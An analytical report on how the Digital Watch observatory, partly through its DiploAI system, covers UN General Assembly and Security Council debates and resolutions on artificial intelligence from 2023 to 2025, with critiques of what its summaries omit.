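# Digital Watch's reporting on AI in the UN General Assembly and Security Council

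## What is Digital Watch, and how does it report on UN debates about AI?

The Digital Watch Observatory, or Digital Watch, is a website and a set of newsletters that track digital policy around the world, including cybersecurity, online trade, and artificial intelligence at the United Nations. It has covered the two AI resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in 2024, national leaders' remarks on AI in the Assembly's General Debate each September, and the Security Council's meetings on AI. People write some of this coverage, and an AI system that its makers call DiploGPT or DiploAI writes some. The site publishes both.

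Digital Watch belongs to the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), a centre for digital policy that the Swiss foreign ministry and the Swiss communications office started in 2014. *About GIP* lists those two offices and the canton of Geneva as the members of the GIP's steering committee. DiploFoundation (Diplo) operates the GIP and builds the AI tools. Diplo is a non-profit that trains diplomats and wants small and developing states to have more say in world affairs. *Diplo & Geneva Internet Platform*, a profile by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says the governments of Malta and Switzerland founded Diplo in 2002. Digital Watch went online on 28 September 2015. Its launch partner, the Internet Society (2015), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, presented it as help for people with limited resources who had to follow many policy processes at once.

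Swiss public money supports the site, but it is hard to tell how much. DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) puts Diplo's total income at €3.15 million and does not break it down by donor. That sum also covers Diplo's courses and its projects with other backers, including Malta, the European Union and the Ford Foundation. The chairman of Diplo's board is a former Swiss ambassador. These ties are relevant because Digital Watch calls itself neutral and summarises speeches by Switzerland as well as other states. They do not show that Swiss officials shape what it publishes.

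The intended readers are mainly diplomats at small missions, the offices that countries keep at the UN. A mission with a handful of staff cannot send someone to every meeting, and some small states have no mission in Geneva. The actual readership is much wider. DiploFoundation counted 798,000 active users of the site in 2024, up from about 451,000 the year before.

The importance of UN news depends a lot on which body it comes from. Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions, including both 2024 resolutions on AI, are non-binding recommendations. The Security Council has only fifteen members, but it bears primary responsibility for international peace and security, as Security Council Report (2026), an independent research group that follows the Council, notes. Under the UN Charter, states must carry out the Council's decisions. On AI, however, the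 Council has mostly held debates. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts two formal meetings before September 2025, convened by the United Kingdom in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024, with a South Korean one then about to follow. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* also discusses a statement that grew out of the Council's interest in technology and stresses that uses of AI must respect international law.

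### The kinds of page

The newsletters are the most conventional part of the coverage. Digital Watch published 48 weekly issues in 2024 and ten monthly ones, the latter in English and French. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #151* (2024), from 15 March, is typical. It opens with a letter signed "Andrijana and the Digital Watch team" (Andrijana Gavrilović is the editor), which mentions the US-led resolution on AI in one sentence, between a European treaty and an Italian privacy investigation. The Assembly adopted that resolution six days later. The monthly issue of July 2024, which appears together with Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #168* (2024), gives the China-led resolution two sentences and calls it non-binding. These brief items are useful for learning that something happened. Despite the staff signature, the newsletters may also have been produced with machine help, since DiploFoundation describes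 the site's curation in 2024 as AI-assisted.

Digital Watch also keeps a library of treaties, resolutions and similar documents, which it calls policy instruments. The library held 335 at the launch in 2015. When one of its pages reproduces a UN text, readers get the UN's own wording.

Digital Watch publishes a digest of each day's speeches in the General Debate. *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA80*, from September 2025, describes itself as the first of a series of "hybrid AI–human reports" and highlights what leaders said about technology that day, including their calls for universal guardrails on AI. The mix of human and machine work has varied from year to year. In 2023, according to Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)*, DiploAI produced the first drafts, and Diplo's experts refined them and added analysis. In 2024 the experts produced the daily updates, then reviewed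 all the material from the debate to extract what leaders had said about AI and digital policy.

A session report covers one meeting and is almost entirely machine-written. Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, on the Security Council's AI debate of 18 July 2023, begins with a note on the project behind it and a warning that it may contain errors. A summary arranged by theme then covers what AI could do for peacekeeping, what risks it brings, and who should govern it. A speaker-by-speaker transcript of the meeting follows.

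### How a session report is made

Diplo staff gave the fullest description of the process in a December 2024 talk at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. The IGF (2024) published the captions, which are rough in places. The staff were describing their reports on the forum's sessions, but the Council pages have largely the same parts.

Gavrilović was once on the team that wrote such reports by hand. A reporter would sit through a 90-minute session, spend two hours writing it up, and do that three times in a day, whereas the AI system can produce 50 reports a day. Gavrilović said that by the third report the sentences no longer made much sense, and when the editors asked what something meant, she sometimes did not remember.

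Diplo first records the session and stores the video in its own archive. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript within 20 to 30 minutes. The transcript is often 17 or 18 pages long, and sometimes 30. Gavrilović considers it more complete than live captions, because a human captioner cannot type every word a fast speaker says.

The software needs help identifying speakers, so staff give it each speaker's name and mark where each contribution starts and ends. This is probably the most important human step for a UN debate, because a summary can only report how Ghana's position differed from Russia's if the right names are attached to the right speeches.

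A language model then condenses the transcript into a report of about 1,000 words, with a shorter summary and a list of key points on top. It also extracts each speaker's main arguments and compares them to produce lists of agreements, partial agreements and disagreements. It adds remarks selected as thought-provoking and questions for follow-up. A knowledge graph, a diagram of people and topics connected by lines, shows who spoke about what.

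In these lists, "agreement" means little more than that speakers made the same point. Jovan Kurbalija, who heads both Diplo and the GIP, pointed out in the talk that the two speakers in his example had not negotiated anything. The software had found something that both of their statements contained. This use of the word is harmless for a conference panel, but in the Security Council "agreement" usually means a text that governments have negotiated, so a reader could easily misunderstand the label.

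Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the page for the Council's meeting of 19 December 2024, is an example of the finished product. The software found 24 arguments in 19 speeches, but only two points of agreement and two of difference. The page also gives more straightforward but less informative statistics. Speakers used 15,606 words in two hours and twelve minutes and said "AI" 377 times, and Russia spoke fastest, at 171 words a minute.

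The last part is a chatbot that answers questions about the meeting. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches the transcripts and related documents for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. Kurbalija said that Diplo insists on showing the source of each answer. When someone in the audience asked about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, Kurbalija replied that it is built into the technology, that Diplo's methods reduce it to a minimum, and that diplomats should keep the final say.

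He also described a use that Diplo had not foreseen. After the speeches in the General Assembly, diplomats asked the system which countries' leaders had supported a pair of ideas, such as climate action and inclusiveness. They then invited colleagues from those countries for coffee to find out whether the speeches reflected real policy and might lead to a joint initiative. Kurbalija knew of two such cases. This seems a more plausible benefit for a small mission than any single summary, since nobody can listen to nearly 200 speeches with a particular question in mind.

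The talk doesn't mention an editor who checks each finished session report against the recording, and at 50 reports a day it would be surprising if there were one. According to a notice on another session report, Digital Watch's *UN Human Rights Council*, DiploAI generates such material automatically from the recording. People label the speakers and annotate the documents that the system draws on, and staff choose the interesting points for the daily digests. Sometimes human analysis follows the AI reports. In July 2024 Digital Watch told readers of its weekly newsletter that AI reports from a UN working group on cybersecurity were already online, and that a human analysis would follow the next week.

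DiploFoundation dates this hybrid reporting to 2023, and it has since become routine. Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting with a human-AI edge* lists events up to February 2026, including the World Economic Forum in Davos, with 50 session reports, and an AI summit in New Delhi.

### The Swiss project on the Security Council

Several of the Security Council reports exist because Switzerland tried out DiploGPT on the Council's meetings during its first term as an elected member, in 2023 and 2024.

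Switzerland explains the aim with a practical complaint. The Council met for about 600 hours in 2023. Anyone can watch the public meetings live, but the verbatim record, the UN's official word-for-word text, can take several weeks to appear, and it comes as a long PDF file that is slow to analyse. AI could open up this material, the Swiss argued, especially for those with limited resources. Switzerland had also campaigned for a more transparent Council since well before it joined. (The United Nations now has a tool of its own that makes transcripts of public meetings.)

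The pilot used AI as a tool to cover ten meetings held between January 2023 and October 2024. The Council's presidency rotates among its members, and each president tends to organise a showpiece debate, known as a signature event. The pilot included only signature events that touched on *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres made proposals on conflict prevention, peacekeeping and new technology. Digital Watch's *Unlocking UN Security Council meetings with AI* brings together the ten meetings, which include debates on climate change and food insecurity, on peacekeeping and on women, peace and security. Only the July 2023 meeting was specifically about AI, though one in October 2024 dealt with scientific developments more broadly. The ten meetings are a poor sample of the Council's daily work, most of which concerns particular conflicts.

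DiploGPT had already reported on several hundred international meetings by then, but mostly on cyber and technology policy. To prepare it for the Council, Switzerland and Diplo gave it the official transcripts of roughly 20 Council meetings and the text of the *New Agenda*. Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council* adds that experts on the Council helped identify over 400 topics in the *New Agenda* and gave about ten rounds of feedback on the question-and-answer feature. The experts' judgement went mainly into this preparation. Both accounts describe it as training, but much of it seems to have consisted of giving the system documents to draw on and correcting its answers, rather than building a new model.

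Each of the ten reports contains the machine transcript, a summary by theme, another by speaker, a knowledge graph and a set of questions and answers. An overall report with a chatbot covers all ten meetings, with 583 speeches by 185 speakers in just under 56 hours. The ready-made questions follow the topics of the *New Agenda*, such as what speakers proposed on conflict prevention or on climate and security. Someone interested in AI therefore has to look for it in answers about other topics. For instance, Guterres's plea that the Council take the lead on AI is one item in a long list of calls for action.

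For the last two meetings, on 21 and 24 October 2024, Diplo provided its reports "just in time", long before an official record could be expected. The July 2023 debate on AI was fifteen months old when the project ended, and its verbatim record had been available for most of that time. For that meeting, the project helped with searching and summarising but offered almost no advantage in speed.

Switzerland later presented the tool to the Council at the December 2024 meeting on AI, as an example of how the technology could support the Council's work. Digital Watch's machine-written report on that meeting therefore covers a speech in which Switzerland, the tool's sponsor, recommends it.

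### Diplo's own standard for AI at the UN

A few months earlier, Diplo had published its view of how the UN should bring AI into its work. An adapted version of the article, *AI@UN*, appeared in Digital Watch's July 2024 newsletter. The article is about the UN's future AI systems, but it is also a good standard for judging Diplo's.

Diplo argues that governments listen to the UN's advice because they believe it is impartial. Diplo expects pressure to automate the reporting and drafting behind that advice, but an off-the-shelf commercial model carries the biases of its data and algorithm, and outsiders have little chance to inspect it. If the UN relied on one, people might doubt whose views its reports reflected. Diplo therefore proposed fifteen principles, beginning with open source. The most relevant to session reports is explainability, which means that every AI-generated report should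 be traceable to the texts, images and sound recordings that went into it. Diplo also sees traceable sources as a remedy for the tendency of AI systems to reduce different positions to their lowest common denominator. The article argues again that AI could help diplomats from small states make up some of their disadvantage against much larger diplomatic services.

Diplo's own system makes its statements fairly easy to trace. The transcript appears below the summary, and the chatbot is meant to point to its sources, so a reader who doubts a sentence can check it against them, although the transcript is also machine-generated. It is less clear how open the system is. Switzerland describes DiploGPT as a combination of proprietary and open-source technology. Kurbalija told the IGF audience that everything Diplo does is based on open source, but in the same session he named OpenAI and Gemini among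 the roughly twelve language models Diplo was using. When a professor from South Korea asked whether Diplo would disclose its settings, as academic authors have to, he promised a link to the list of models and added that some elements of a neural network cannot be explained.

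## What did Digital Watch report about AI in the General Assembly?

AI was one of the big themes of the General Debate in September 2023, and Digital Watch made it the top story of its weekly newsletter. In *DW Weekly #129* (2023), Stephanie Borg Psaila, Diplo's director of digital policy, wrote that more than a third of the leaders who had spoken so far had raised concerns about AI risks. The debate still had a day left. She gave no exact number or list of names, so the count is hard to check.

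A daily report on the same page, covering the speeches of 22 and 23 September, gives a better idea of what leaders said. Oliver Dowden, the UK's deputy prime minister, spoke of reducing the risk of human extinction from AI and of more familiar dangers, such as deepfakes and terrorist attacks on government systems. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, warned that AI-driven weapons would leave leaders so little time to decide that humans might have no part in the decision, and that AI had increased the danger of nuclear escalation. The prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda backed Guterres's appeal for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel was far more hopeful. Digital Watch gave him the most space, quoting two paragraphs of his speech and one sentence of Dowden's.

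Borg Psaila concluded that a new UN body to govern AI would eventually be created. Some of her evidence was good. Guterres, who had raised the idea in the Security Council that July, said the UN was ready to host the discussions. Spain offered to host the headquarters of a future International Artificial Intelligence Agency, and South Korea said it would support a new organisation under the UN. The rest of her case was weaker. She counted as supporters some leaders who had only said that no country could govern AI alone. Her last piece of evidence was a passage in which Dowden compared the present to the moment before Edison's electric light. His point was that nobody knows how far the technology will go, which isn't an argument for a UN agency. Dowden did call for "a new form of multilateralism", but that could equally have meant the AI summit that the UK was about to host.

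It was also unclear what form the new body would take. Guterres had mentioned three models with very different jobs: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research. Borg Psaila's warning about the body's mandate proved a better forecast than her headline. She wrote that an overambitious mandate could halt progress, as had happened in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, while a light one might have little power but would be more likely to be approved.

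### The two resolutions of 2024

The Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI without a vote, and neither created a new body. Adoption without a vote means that no state insisted on voting. This is weaker than unanimous support, since a government can dislike parts of a text and still let it pass.

The US-led text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is the broader of the two. It covers help for developing countries and also lists 17 ways to promote trustworthy AI, such as testing systems for risks before deployment, labelling AI-generated content and studying the effects on jobs. The China-led text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), concentrates on capacity building and covers it in more practical detail, including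 training courses, joint research laboratories and technology transfer on agreed terms.

| | US-led resolution (78/265) | China-led resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that helps to meet the UN's development goals | More international help for developing countries to build, use and benefit from AI |
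| Sponsors | 55 on the draft of 11 March; over 120 at adoption, including China | 28 on the draft of 25 June; over 140 at adoption, including the US |
| Human rights | Respect for rights throughout a system's life, and a call to stop using certain systems | Respect for rights in general terms, with no call to stop using any system |
| Business | A "non-discriminatory business environment", as part of a long paragraph on the private sector | The same phrase, in a paragraph of its own |
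| Military AI | Outside the resolution's scope | Outside the resolution's scope |
| Follow-up | No new report | A report by the Secretary-General on developing countries' difficulties, for the session that began in September 2025 |

The two drafts started with different groups of sponsors, and only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia appear on both lists. By the time of adoption, the two rivals were sponsoring each other's texts. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been lobbying China since December, according to Axios' *Scoop*, published shortly before the March vote was due. American diplomats accepted comments from 120 countries, and developing countries got new language on threats to jobs and on the basic infrastructure people need before they can use AI. In July the US sponsored China's resolution in turn. Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed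 Resolution on AI* (2024) still presented the outcome as part of a contest between Beijing and Washington. The Associated Press was more optimistic. Lederer's *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024) described the two countries as cooperating on these first steps, even though each wanted to shape the technology's future.

#### The call to stop using some systems

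Paragraph 5 of the US-led text has the strongest language in either resolution. In it, the Assembly calls on states and, where applicable, others such as companies to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that nobody could operate in line with international human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to people's enjoyment of their rights, especially people who are already vulnerable.

The word "cease" means the clause covers systems already in use as well as future ones. But the Assembly did not name any systems, such as facial recognition or predictive policing, or say who should judge whether a risk is undue. A government that ignores the clause faces no penalty, because the resolution is only a recommendation. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a summary in a journal of the American Society of International Law, points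 out that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules and starts no process towards a treaty. Still, campaigners can quote the clause at governments, and ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, strongly commended it. The clause is the closest either text comes to a prohibition, and the China-led resolution contains nothing like it.

#### The business clause

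In paragraph 6 of the China-led resolution, the Assembly calls on the international community to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made clear that this wording was aimed at a rule the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June, which would restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Lederer reported that Fu, speaking to the press on the day of adoption, called these measures sanctions, asked the US to lift them, and said that they did not foster an inclusive business environment.

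Fu's reported complaint was about investment, which is a separate policy from the US export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. People sometimes connect the clause with those controls, which makes sense, since a country that cannot buy the best chips could easily call that discriminatory. The resolution's preamble also expresses concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hold back AI development. That looks like another hint at sanctions, though the text doesn't name any.

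Almost the same phrase was already in paragraph 9 of the US-led text, where the Assembly recognises that governments, companies and others need to work together more to create such an environment. China turned those few words in a long paragraph into a direct call. The US had already accepted the wording, and nothing in the July resolution obliged it to change course, which may help explain why it could sponsor the resolution while its Treasury was preparing the restrictions.

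### What readers learned about the resolutions

Digital Watch covered the US-led resolution twice in eight days. The newsletter of 15 March linked to a full update, *US-led UN General Assembly Resolution endeavours to achieve equitable and safe global*. The update is a reasonable introduction that covers the gap between rich and poor countries, the link to the development goals and the warning against malicious uses of AI, and explains that such resolutions are not legally binding. It oversells the draft on one point, by listing the creation of a global framework among the key objectives. The draft had the more modest goal of encouraging states and others to develop frameworks and make them work together across borders.

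After the adoption, the item in Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #152* (2024) was a single sentence saying that the resolution "could mark a key stride" towards a global framework for responsible AI. It has almost nothing about the resolution's contents. The full text is very likely *UN General Assembly adopts first-ever resolution on AI* from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy in which Diplo takes part, since it has the same title and opening sentence. The CADE article is much more useful because it gives the 123 supporting countries, mentions that Russia and China took part in the negotiations, and describes the help developing countries should get. It also says that states adopted the resolution "unanimously without a vote", which blurs the difference between supporting a text and not objecting to it.

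Digital Watch reported that the resolution supports human rights, but both full articles omit the human rights clause, which calls for an end to the use of certain systems. They also omit the exclusion of military AI. Lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the human rights clause, since each article spends several paragraphs on principles that hardly anyone would dispute. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024), a story of similar length published by the UN's own news service on the day of the adoption, quoted the clause near the top.

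The China-led resolution got less attention in the newsletters. The July 2024 issue gave it two sentences, which covered its main purpose and its appeal to international organisations and financial institutions for support. They didn't mention that the US had co-sponsored it, arguably the most newsworthy fact, or that the Secretary-General now had to write a report. A few paragraphs later, under the heading of technologies, Digital Watch reported American plans to restrict investment in China. Together, the two items contained all the elements of Fu's complaint, but Digital Watch didn't connect them.

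Digital Watch's resource pages, which should be the most durable part of its coverage, are uneven. *UN General Assembly resolution on AI* summarizes the US-led resolution in four sentences so general that they could describe most international statements on AI. The summary again leaves out the human rights clause and the military exclusion.

Digital Watch published the full text of the China-led resolution, but with an incomplete list of sponsors. The page it labels the "'China' AI Resolution", the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), includes the business clause, the military exclusion and the request for a report. The page is dated July 2024, but the document on it is the draft of 25 June. The paragraphs read the same as in the adopted version, so anyone who quotes them will get the wording right. The draft lists 28 sponsors, including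 China, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela, but no member of the European Union. Someone who took this for the final list would think that China had rallied a fairly small group, mostly of developing countries, when the resolution had more than 140 sponsors, including the US.

### The General Debates of 2024 and 2025

By September 2024 Guterres was describing AI as an existential threat alongside the climate crisis. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024) led with his speech. Brazil warned about a few companies or countries holding most of the world's knowledge, and Colombia wanted public power to control AI. The US spoke of both scientific progress and profound risks. Chile asked for algorithms that outsiders could trace and audit. Tajikistan proposed another UN resolution, on the economic opportunities AI could create. Digital Watch noted that on the last day Djibouti thanked the US for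 leading the work on the March resolution.

These reports are useful for finding out which country raised which issue, but less useful for judging how much AI mattered in the debate. Digital Watch includes only the remarks on digital policy, so a leader who spent one sentence on AI and twenty minutes on a war would appear only as a speaker on AI. Just Security, a US publication on law and security, wrote that the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan, humanitarian emergencies, climate change and development dominated that week, though it also called AI a key topic. Digital Watch sometimes noted how much attention AI received. *Digital on Day 2 of UNGA79* (2024) reported that AI had received notably less attention than on the first day.

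Human-written summaries also contained small mistakes. The summary of the last day, labelled as written by humans, dates the speeches to 29 September 2024, a Sunday when the Assembly did not meet. The debate ended the next day.

In 2025 Digital Watch replaced its connected prose with bullet points sorted by topic, each followed by the speakers' names in brackets. This makes a day's speeches quicker to scan, but it can hide who said what. For example, one entry in the report on the first day combines a call for universal guardrails, common standards and ethical norms with support for the UN's new AI bodies, and attributes all of it to both Guterres and Kazakhstan. The entry doesn't show whether both speakers made every point, so a diplomat seeking sponsors for a text on common standards couldn't tell from it whether Kazakhstan had called for them. In its 2023 reports, Digital Watch attributed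 most positions to a named minister.

The bullets are clearer where only one country made the point. The only US entry that day describes a plan to build an AI verification system to enforce the biological weapons convention. Mozambique raised the danger of autonomous weapons, and South Korea warned of a dystopia of inequality and human rights abuses if governments did not manage AI in time. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 5 of UNGA80* reported that four days later delegates were asking for international norms to manage the risks of AI, including in military uses. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a story from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported similar appeals in September 2026.

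### Was the 2023 prediction right?

On 26 August 2025, less than two years after Borg Psaila's newsletter, the General Assembly set up two UN bodies for AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It did so by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). States had agreed to create the two bodies in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, but needed several months of negotiations in New York to settle how they would work.

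Mishra and Manger (2025) explain in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the Panel has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and not as representatives of their governments. The United Nations calls the Panel the first global scientific body on AI. Its job is to assess how the technology is changing people's lives. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the host welcomed thousands of participants at the opening session (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*).

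Borg Psaila was right that something would come fairly soon. Of the models Guterres had mentioned, the Panel is closest to the IPCC. Neither body can inspect an AI company the way the IAEA inspects a nuclear plant, and neither is the agency whose headquarters Spain had offered to host. If "a new AI governance body" means one that sets and enforces rules, her prediction has not come true. The outcome fits her own warning much better. States agreed on the light version because it required little of them.

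CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* welcomes the resolution as a turning point in global AI governance. Mishra and Manger also welcomed it, as a timely and substantive step, but their title describes the situation more soberly.

States have found it much harder to agree on military AI. In March 2024, Thomas-Greenfield hoped the talks on the US-led resolution would become a model for later talks on peace and security, including the responsible military use of AI. That July, Fu told reporters that some countries were considering an Assembly resolution on military AI and that China broadly supported the idea. When states voted on resolutions about military AI in November 2025, the US and Russia opposed them.

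The exclusion of military AI from both 2024 resolutions probably helped make adoption without a vote possible, because governments could support principles for civilian AI without accepting any limits on their armed forces. Digital Watch's General Debate reports had recorded leaders' fears about autonomous weapons since 2023, but its articles and summary on the US-led resolution never mentioned that the text left such weapons out. A reader who relied on them could easily have believed that all 193 member states had agreed on principles for AI in general, and would have been surprised by the votes.

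## What did Digital Watch report from the Security Council's meetings on AI?

The Stimson Center notes that the US-led and China-led resolutions left out military AI, which the General Assembly addressed in a separate resolution in December 2024. The Security Council has discussed military AI since its first debate on AI. Digital Watch published session reports on the Council's first two formal meetings on AI, in July 2023 and December 2024. In both reports, the summary covers the broad themes, but most of the sharper remarks appear only in the transcript.

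### July 2023

James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, chaired the Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. Guterres, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng briefed the members before they spoke.

Guterres said AI would be hard to govern because some powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, unlike nuclear material, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. He welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity, with the IAEA, the civil aviation organisation and the IPCC as possible models. The entity would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, supply expertise that governments lacked, and run whatever monitoring and governance systems states agreed on. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board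 to report on the options by the end of the year.

His demands on weapons were more specific. He wanted states to conclude, by 2026, a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. He also asked them to agree that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons.

Clark told the Council that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to companies, including his own. A decade earlier, he said, researchers had taught an AI system to play old computer games, and systems built with the same techniques could now beat military pilots in simulated air fights. He warned that people could misuse AI, since a system that understands biology might also help to build a biological weapon. He also said that developers didn't understand the systems they were making, and compared them to people building engines without the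 science of combustion. He asked the members to think of AI as a form of labour that only a few companies could produce and sell, which would give those companies great political influence.

Clark said governments should invest in ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and flaws. He argued that because no standards for such tests existed, companies knew far more than the officials supposed to hold them accountable. His proposal is a modest and sensible place to start, but testing can't settle who should be allowed to build the most powerful systems, a question Clark raised and left to governments.

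Yi told the Council that current AI systems lack real understanding and should never replace human decision-making. He also suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI. None of this is in Digital Watch's thematic summary, which mentions "AI experts" but neither Clark nor Yi.

The summary covers the states' views better. Japan thought AI could make the Council itself more efficient and transparent, while Ghana and Ecuador saw uses for it in early warning of conflicts and in protecting peacekeepers. The United States, China and France worried about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, disinformation and terrorism. Ecuador and Malta wanted humans to stay in control of weapons, and Brazil and Switzerland were among those that favoured banning or strictly regulating autonomous weapons. Gabon and Mozambique warned that AI could deepen inequality between countries. The United Arab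 Emirates wanted rules soon, but not so many that they would hold back innovation in emerging economies.

Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at that stage and wanted more specialised, scientific discussion first. The summary covers this objection in one sentence, although it was probably the most important disagreement of the day, because Russia can veto any Council resolution on the subject.

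Mozambique's deputy foreign minister began his speech by assuring the Council that only humans had written it.

### December 2024

The Council's members held some informal meetings before they returned to AI formally. One, in December 2023, was about hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The second formal meeting took place on 19 December 2024, with US Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. Guterres spoke again, followed by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. The session report, Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), gives each of the main governments a sentence or two:

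- The United States favoured an approach based on global consensus and pointed to the international network of AI safety institutes that it had launched the month before.
- China called for clear guidelines, better governance measures and more cooperation. It wanted equal access for developing countries and opposed rules drawn up by a small number of states.
- Russia accused Western countries of trying to dominate AI governance, and again objected to AI as a separate subject for the Council.
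- The United Kingdom described its AI Safety Summit and its help for developing countries.
- Japan presented the Hiroshima AI process, in which the G7 group of rich democracies had produced principles and a code of conduct for AI developers.

The American position looks much bolder in the transcript than in the summary, which doesn't mention enforcement. Blinken said that the Council should use its collective power to "help set, update, and eventually enforce international norms on AI". The power to enforce sets the Council apart from every other UN body, so it was remarkable that its most powerful member mentioned enforcement in connection with AI.

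The summary also leaves out much of Russia's speech. It covers concern for developing countries, remarks on culture and references to "historical international agreements", but the Russian representative spent much of the speech attacking the United States. He complained that eight days earlier Washington had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies, one of them a specialist in facial recognition. He contrasted this with the US-led resolution's promise of a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. China had used almost the same phrase in July to complain about American investment rules.

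Britain said in its speech that it had given £58 million for research on responsible AI in six African countries, and that it was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's peace operations department.

#### Algeria, Sierra Leone and Guyana

Algeria, Sierra Leone and Guyana all wanted more capacity building and a smaller digital divide, and the summary groups them on that basis, but each also raised other issues. Algeria wanted a binding framework against the misuse of military AI, and international bodies in which developing countries would be "equal architects" and not just observers. Sierra Leone feared that AI-generated disinformation could destabilise African countries where digital infrastructure is still developing. It endorsed the African Union's position that AI should put people's well-being ahead of companies' interests and military objectives. Guyana spoke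 about weapons that select their own targets and about reports of drones watching and sometimes attacking civilians in the Middle East. Guyana and Sierra Leone both backed a global AI fund for developing countries, which Guterres's advisory board had recommended.

#### LeCun and Guterres

The sharpest contrast at the meeting was between two briefers. Guterres said that AI was eroding human control over the use of force and that every delay in creating international guardrails increased the danger for everyone. He said that combining AI with nuclear weapons could be disastrous, and that humanity's fate must never depend on "the black box of an algorithm".

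LeCun, who spoke next, said there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed any existential risk, or even much more of a threat than search engines and textbooks. He argued that these systems could not really reason or plan. He expected AI to match and surpass human intellect, probably within a decade or two, but was confident that such systems would obey people and stay under their control. He gave little support for this beyond comparing the systems' guardrails to laws that nobody could break. LeCun also had a stake in the matter, because Meta gave its models away and he was asking governments not to hinder the spread of open-source AI.

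Digital Watch's readers could easily miss the dispute. The summary leaves out LeCun's views, and the software listed him with Guterres among the speakers who agreed that AI has both opportunities and risks. It described the meeting's tone as "cautious optimism mixed with concern", which is roughly a blend of the two men's views.

The software did better with the two points of difference it listed. One was between the American approach to AI governance and those of China and Russia. The other was between Slovenia, which wanted the Council to consider AI regularly in its work on particular conflicts, and Russia, which didn't want the Council to take up AI as a separate subject. As a current example, Slovenia cited reports that AI was helping to identify targets in densely populated parts of Gaza.

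Digital Watch also listed five issues as unresolved:

1. how to ensure human control over military AI
2. how to put global governance into practice while respecting national sovereignty
3. what concrete steps would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries
4. how to balance innovation against risk
5. what the Security Council's own role should be

The list is fair but very general, and most of it could have come from any conference on AI that year. The exception is the last item, which the Council's members could settle themselves but still haven't.

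### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

A web search found no Digital Watch session report on the Council's AI debates in September 2025 or September 2026. A page on the 2026 debate may still exist, since search engines can take months to list new pages. The information below comes mainly from the UN, the press and research centres.

CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* partly makes up for the lack of a Digital Watch report for 2025. The article names no author, so Diplo, which takes part in CADE, may or may not have written it. The UN's machine transcript, *Open debate of the Security Council*, also makes the missing report matter less than it would have in 2023.

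#### 24 September 2025

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the debate. Guterres set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, protection against AI-generated deception in conflicts, and help for countries without AI capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told the Council that, if current trends continued, AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years, and that nobody yet knew how to make such systems reliably safe. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries were building all the most advanced models. She called for smaller systems that learn from far less data.

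The United States had completely reversed its position. CADE reported that it opposed centralised global control and warned against overregulation, which is accurate but milder than the wording in the UN's press account, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. There, the American representative "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert such control, and included worries about "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endangered progress. Britain, moving in the opposite direction, told the Council in its statement, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, that superintelligence was already "on the horizon".

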